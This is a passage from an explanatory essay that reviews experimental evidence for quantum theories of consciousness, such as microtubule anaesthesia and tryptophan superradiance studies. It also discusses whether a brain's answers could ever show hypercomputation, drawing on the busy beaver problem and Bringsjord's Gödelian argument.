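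Hameroff and Penrose replied in 2014 with measurements by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan. Single microtubules normally conduct electricity very poorly, but the group found that they conducted well at warm temperatures and particular frequencies of alternating current, such as 8.9 megahertz. A whole microtubule conducted better than a single tubulin, and longer microtubules conducted better than shorter ones. These results are weaker evidence of coherent quantum states than Hameroff and Penrose claim, because ordinary electrical circuits also respond strongly at particular frequencies, and the measurements did not show that any tubulins were in a superposition.

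Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2014) responded to the 2014 paper with a comment, *The revised Penrose-Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness*, in which they called the new version scientifically unjustified. According to Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, they asked for an exact description of the quantum states that serve as qubits, an account of how these become entangled, and a way to keep them coherent for long enough. The review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* reports that, as of March 2026, estimates of the coherence time still differed by orders of magnitude and nobody had demonstrated quantum processing in the microtubules of a living brain.

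### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Anaesthetic gases remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's activity intact. According to Orch OR, they do this by damping quantum effects in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay unconsciousness.

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They repeatedly put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane, a common anaesthetic, and timed how long the rat could still turn itself over when placed on its back. After several sessions they injected the rat with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and continued the sessions for up to 22 days. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

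After receiving the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight rats took longer to do so.

However, the drug sessions always came after the control sessions, and rats can develop tolerance to isoflurane. The experiment had no comparison group that received dummy injections on the same schedule throughout. Khan and colleagues estimated from sessions two days apart that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds, and they considered even this too high. But four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days of sessions. After a break of 41 days, these rats slowed by a further 4.5 seconds per day, the same rate as the eight rats after the drug. When Khan and colleagues left out eight extreme measurements, the confidence interval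 for the drug's effect fell to 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance could account for most or all of the remaining effect.

Later studies give some support to a link between microtubules and anaesthesia. Ma and Wang (*Quantum theories of consciousness*, 2026) report that a study in mice broadly replicated the rat result with other drugs that act on microtubules, and that a study of surgical patients linked earlier chemotherapy with such drugs to changed sensitivity to anaesthetic gases. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, calls the mouse result a dramatic confirmation but describes the patients' resistance to the gases as slight. Ma and Wang still ask for larger experiments in independent laboratories, with the analysis fixed in advance.

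Even if Khan and colleagues' result were confirmed, it could be explained without quantum computing. Neurons use microtubules to carry materials to their synapses, so a drug or gas that acts on microtubules could change how neurons communicate. Khan and colleagues accept that their result is potentially consistent with such explanations, but they think it fits Orch OR better because Orch OR predicted it.

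### Light from tryptophan

More direct evidence comes from tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits it. Ma and Wang describe two experiments. In one, Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that the energy of an absorbed photon travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, farther than they expected if it simply hopped between molecules. In the other, published in 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that large microtubule networks show superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together, faster than each would alone. Babcock's team found that tubulin gave off a larger share of the light it absorbed when it was assembled into microtubules, as expected from superradiance.

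*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that anaesthetics reduced the distance the energy travelled, from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to the anaesthetics weakening electrical interactions between the tryptophans.

These are real quantum effects at room temperature, but on a much smaller scale than Orch OR requires. A tubulin is about 8 nanometres long, so even without an anaesthetic the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin. The excitations involve electrons and last nanoseconds, whereas the theory needs displaced nuclei in billions of tubulins, and its original form needs them to stay displaced for milliseconds. The newer version needs 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is closer to the measured lifetimes, but it requires the most tubulins. Ma and Wang add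 that most of the evidence comes from microtubules outside a living brain.

### Other quantum events that might affect neurons

The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a different source of quantum events, the spins of phosphorus nuclei. Nuclear spins interact only weakly with their surroundings, so they can remain in superposition much longer than electrons or whole proteins. He proposes that small calcium phosphate clusters called Posner molecules each hold six of these nuclei. Two entangled clusters could enter different neurons and release their calcium at the same moment, which would make both neurons release transmitter. This gives a clearer path from a quantum event to a spike than Orch OR does.

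Evidence for the proposal is thin. Ma and Wang report that nobody has observed entangled nuclei in Posner molecules, and that some calculations suggest the entanglement would last much less than a second. In one experiment, researchers injected mice with two forms of calcium, only one of which has nuclear spin. The two forms counteracted an anaesthetic equally well, although the proposal suggests that spin should matter.

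Christian Kerskens and colleagues claim to have found entanglement in the whole human brain. They used a magnetic resonance scan designed to suppress ordinary signals and detected a small remaining signal that followed the heartbeat. The physicist Warren Warren objects that the brain's pulsing with each heartbeat could produce such a signal without entanglement. Ma and Wang found no independent replication.

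Neither proposal includes an uncomputable law. Fisher's clusters would give neurons correlated random events, which a program can simulate by using coin tosses to choose both neurons' outcomes together.

### What a positive result would establish

If all these experiments succeeded and showed that neurons run large quantum computations in their microtubules, the brain would be a quantum computer, but by Deutsch's argument it would still compute only what a Turing machine can. With 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins as qubits, though, a simulator might have to track a number of amplitudes about six billion digits long.

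Proof that gravity collapses the superpositions would not show that brains compute more than a Turing machine, since the outcomes could still be random and follow the Born rule. An experiment on anaesthetics cannot distinguish random collapse from collapse under Penrose's uncomputable law, because a gas that prevents superpositions from forming would prevent both.

Supporters of quantum theories of consciousness can accept this. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, a 2025 review by Michael Wiest, who took part in the rat experiment, separates the claim that consciousness depends on quantum collapse in microtubules from the claim that it is uncomputable. Wiest considers the second claim possible, partly because human reason is so hard to model with classical neural networks. The recent proofs by AI systems have weakened that argument. The microtubule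 experiments do not support the second claim, because none measures which outcome a collapse selects.

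## What would count as evidence that a brain exceeds a Turing machine

The claim that brains exceed Turing machines rests for now on what people can do, such as recognising mathematical truths, because there is no physical evidence of an uncomputable process in neurons.

### Why a record of answers is not proof

In *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958), Martin Davis asked how we could rule out the possibility that extraterrestrial visitors might one day give us a device that computes an uncomputable function. Davis's later essay *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* addresses the opposite difficulty of confirming that a device does this. Even if engineers guarantee that a machine's output is an uncomputable sequence, we can only ever observe finitely many terms, and any finite list of terms begins both computable and uncomputable sequences.

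The same applies to a person, as Maudlin argued against Penrose. Someone who answered one yes-or-no question every second for eighty years would give about 2.5 billion answers, which would fit in a file of about 315 megabytes.

This is partly a general problem about evidence. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* reduces checking an alleged oracle to the problem of induction, which is how finitely many observations can support a claim about infinitely many cases. *Oracle hypermachines faced with the verification problem* goes further and holds that even people who had built a hypercomputer could not claim that it hypercomputes. That seems too strong because, as Penrose told Maudlin, finitely many observations do support theories in physics. The opposite claim, that brains do not exceed Turing machines, also covers cases nobody will ever observe.

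A record of correct answers favours hypercomputation over a rival explanation only if hypercomputation makes that record more likely. Suppose a person correctly answers twenty yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A guesser would manage this about once in a million attempts, so we can dismiss guessing. But a program that worked out the answers would also get all twenty right, so the record doesn't favour a hypercomputer over that program.

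### Recognising a hypercomputer

*How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) treats an alleged hypercomputer as a black box. Testers see its inputs, its outputs and how long each answer takes. They could begin with programs that they already know will halt or run forever. A wrong answer would show that the box is not a halting oracle, but a perfect score would not show that it is one. Testers who know that a program never halts normally have a proof, and an ordinary computer searching through all possible proofs would eventually find it too.

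Programs whose behaviour nobody knows would make a harder test, but the testers could check only some of the answers. Running a program can show that it halts, which confirms "halts" or refutes "never halts". It cannot show that the program never halts, because a program that is still running might stop later. To make a wrong "halts" detectable, the testers could require the box to print, with every "halts", a number of steps within which the program will stop. Running the program for that many steps would expose a wrong number, but a faulty box might print digits forever and never finish the number.

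The box cannot always supply a proof of "never halts" either, because every sound formal system leaves some true statements of this kind unproved.

Testers can sometimes verify an ability they lack. Leitsch and colleagues give the example of a box that can tell whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. If the box reports that two networks differ, a tester secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the box which network it came from. If the networks were the same, the box could only guess, and its chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row would be below one in a million.

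No such exchange can work for the halting problem if a program can calculate its maximum length in advance. An exchange of limited length can go in only finitely many ways. A program could examine them all, calculate how well the best possible box would do, and so decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

Leitsch and colleagues suggest that speed could be informative. If a box settled every test case in a time unrelated to the length of the known proofs, it would at least be behaving differently from a program that searches for proofs. A similar test for people might ask whether each of 100 programs, none with a known shortcut, stops within a trillion steps. A computer could check each one in under an hour. Neurons fire at most several hundred times a second, so a brain could not follow a trillion steps one after another in a minute. Getting all 100 right at a minute each would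 be an extraordinary ability, but it would not prove hypercomputation, because the step limit makes the question computable and the person could be using an undiscovered shortcut. Nobody has demonstrated such an ability.

Pérez Castillo (2026), in *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions*, assumes that for every reproducible laboratory procedure with finite instructions, some program returns the same reports, but concedes that this would be false if a reproducible experiment systematically gave results that no Turing machine could compute. No list of reports could show this, since experimenters can only try finitely many inputs. They would need a well-supported general law about how the experiment behaves on untried inputs.

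### The busy beaver problem

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver problem in 1962. According to Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits*, he was dissatisfied with Turing's self-referential proof and wanted a simpler form of the halting problem. The busy beaver problem concerns all Turing machines that have n internal states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape of zeros. Some of these machines run forever, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before halting.

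If we knew S(n), we could decide whether any n-state machine halts on this tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine that has not halted by then never will. A program that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. However, a program can contain any single value of S(n), since each value is a number.

The table of a machine with n states and two symbols has 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry is either "halt" or one of 4n instructions, which specify the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. This gives (4n + 1)²ⁿ machines.

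| States | Possible machines | Longest run that halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | about 7 billion | 107 |
| 5 | about 16.7 trillion | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 60,000 trillion | unknown |

In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady published a solution twenty years later, after ruling out the last machines by reading long printouts of their behaviour. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record required showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do it.

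Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration on the problem in 2022. Hundreds of people joined, most of them without academic posts. In 2024 a contributor who uses the name mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, explain how it works:

1. A program fills in a machine's table only as the running machine needs each entry. This avoids examining machines that differ only in entries they never use, and with other savings it reduces 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789.
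2. The program runs these machines to find the ones that halt. None takes more than 47,176,870 steps.
3. Programs called deciders try to prove that the rest never halt. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. A machine that starts inside such a set can never halt.
4. The deciders left thirteen machines unsettled, and people wrote a separate proof for each. One of these machines starts repeating itself only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

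People invented the methods, and computers applied them to millions of cases and checked the result. Because the whole argument is a formal proof, a program that listed every possible Coq proof would eventually have found it. Finding the five-state value therefore did not require a hypercomputer.

The six-state case is much harder. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the collaborators, listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. S(6) is known to exceed 2↑↑↑5, an exponential tower of twos whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. As Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) points out, nobody could physically write out such numbers in ordinary notation. Nobody could wait for a machine to run that long either, so in practice even showing that it halts may require a proof.

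One undecided machine, Antihydra, follows a rule similar to the one in the Collatz conjecture, which says that you will always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, but BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* still lists the question as unsolved. The number of machines that people and programs settled rose clearly in September 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the rise to AI solvers.

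Correctly predicting whether one of these machines halts can be weak evidence that a brain exceeds a Turing machine. For five states, a program can get every answer right by running each machine for 47,176,870 steps and printing "never halts" if it is still running, so a perfect score is no evidence at all. For six states, someone could write down predictions now and wait for the proofs. But probabilistic arguments already strongly suggest the answer for most of the hard machines, and a program can use those arguments too. BusyBeaverWiki mentions one machine with an estimated 3/5 chance of running forever and a 2/5 chance of halting. If a person correctly predicted that it would run forever, the odds that this person was an oracle, rather than someone guessing at random with those probabilities, would rise by a factor of only 5/3.

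### Bringsjord's argument

Bringsjord and colleagues (2006), in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem*, drew a much bolder conclusion from the same problem. They describe their argument as "formidable, not conclusive". It uses Σ(n), the largest number of 1s that a halting n-state machine leaves on its tape, which is uncomputable for the same reason as S(n). Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, sets out the two main statements:

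- Computationalism: every person is a Turing machine whose complexity is at most some fixed number k.
- The premise about minds: if the human mind can compute Σ(n), it can eventually compute Σ(n + 1).

Σ(1) is 1, which anyone can work out. By the premise, the mind can then eventually compute Σ(2), Σ(3) and every later value. No Turing machine can do this, so computationalism is false. Without the limit k, a defender of computationalism could respond to each newly found value by proposing a larger machine with a longer built-in list of values.

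The logic is sound, but the premise assumes nearly all of the conclusion. If people can work out the first value, the premise amounts to saying they can compute an uncomputable function. The evidence for the premise is that people have found the first few values, with about forty years between the fourth and the fifth. In *Busy Beaver Updates*, written before the five-state proof, Aaronson thought it entirely plausible that our civilisation would never find the six-state value.

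Hertel offered progress on Σ(5) as numerical evidence that minds hypercompute. Standard methods had left 1,676,482 five-state machines undecided, and Hertel showed that 1,468,620 of them never halt. The method encodes the tape as two whole numbers, looks for a pattern in how they grow, and proves by induction that the pattern continues forever. In one example, the first number repeatedly takes values of the form 4ⁿ − 1. But Hertel had automated these proofs, so the evidence is an ordinary program proving that machines do not halt, which shows that Σ(5) was within reach of computers.

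The axioms that mathematicians use may also limit progress. According to Blanchard and colleagues, there is a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this and so cannot establish the value of S(748). Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot establish even S(20). People could go further by adopting stronger axioms, but the premise requires them to keep choosing correct ones forever. Penrose makes the same assumption about ideal mathematicians, and the busy beaver record does not independently support it.

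Getting from one Busy Beaver value to the next also takes little information. Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, asks how many extra bits a program would need to do it. At most about 60,000 trillion six-state machines halt, so the exact number fits into 56 bits. A program given that number could run all the six-state machines in parallel until that many had halted, and the last to stop would give S(6). Whoever finds S(6) therefore supplies at most 56 bits that such a program lacked. Only an endless series of successes, which no one can observe, would need an uncomputable source.

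### What a physical theory could add

We trust a pocket calculator on sums nobody has tried before because we know how it works. Leitsch and colleagues make this point about digital computers in general. If we understood the mechanism of a hypercomputer equally well, we could have a reason to trust its answers without checking each one.

A theory of collapse might say that a certain kind of superposition collapses to the left if a corresponding Turing machine halts and to the right if it does not. Experimenters could test it on five-state machines, since they know which of those halt. They could also test the theory's other predictions, such as how long superpositions last. A rival theory might say that the superposition collapses to the left only if the machine halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. This rule is computable, and it would fit the same data.

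Still, physicists would have a reason to prefer the uncomputable rule if the limit of 10¹⁰⁰ steps appeared nowhere else in physics and explained nothing. Such a limit would be unsurprising in a brain, which has a finite size, energy supply and lifetime. A record of human answers therefore fits a limited, computable ability at least as well as an unlimited one. A tested law of nature with an uncomputable selection rule would be stronger evidence than any such record, because the success of the whole theory would support the rule.

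The law alone would not be enough, because neurons would have to use it. Experimenters would need to specify beforehand which neural states represent the question and which represent the answer, since a code chosen afterwards could make almost any activity look like correct answers. They would also need to show that blocking the collapses removed the ability but left the person otherwise able to reason.

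Other findings would make hypercomputation less likely. If large superpositions collapsed when Penrose's formula predicts, but with the ordinary Born frequencies, the outcomes could still contain well-hidden answers to uncomputable problems, but there would be less reason to suspect it. If a computable theory predicted both the timing and the frequencies, there would be nothing left for an uncomputable rule to explain.
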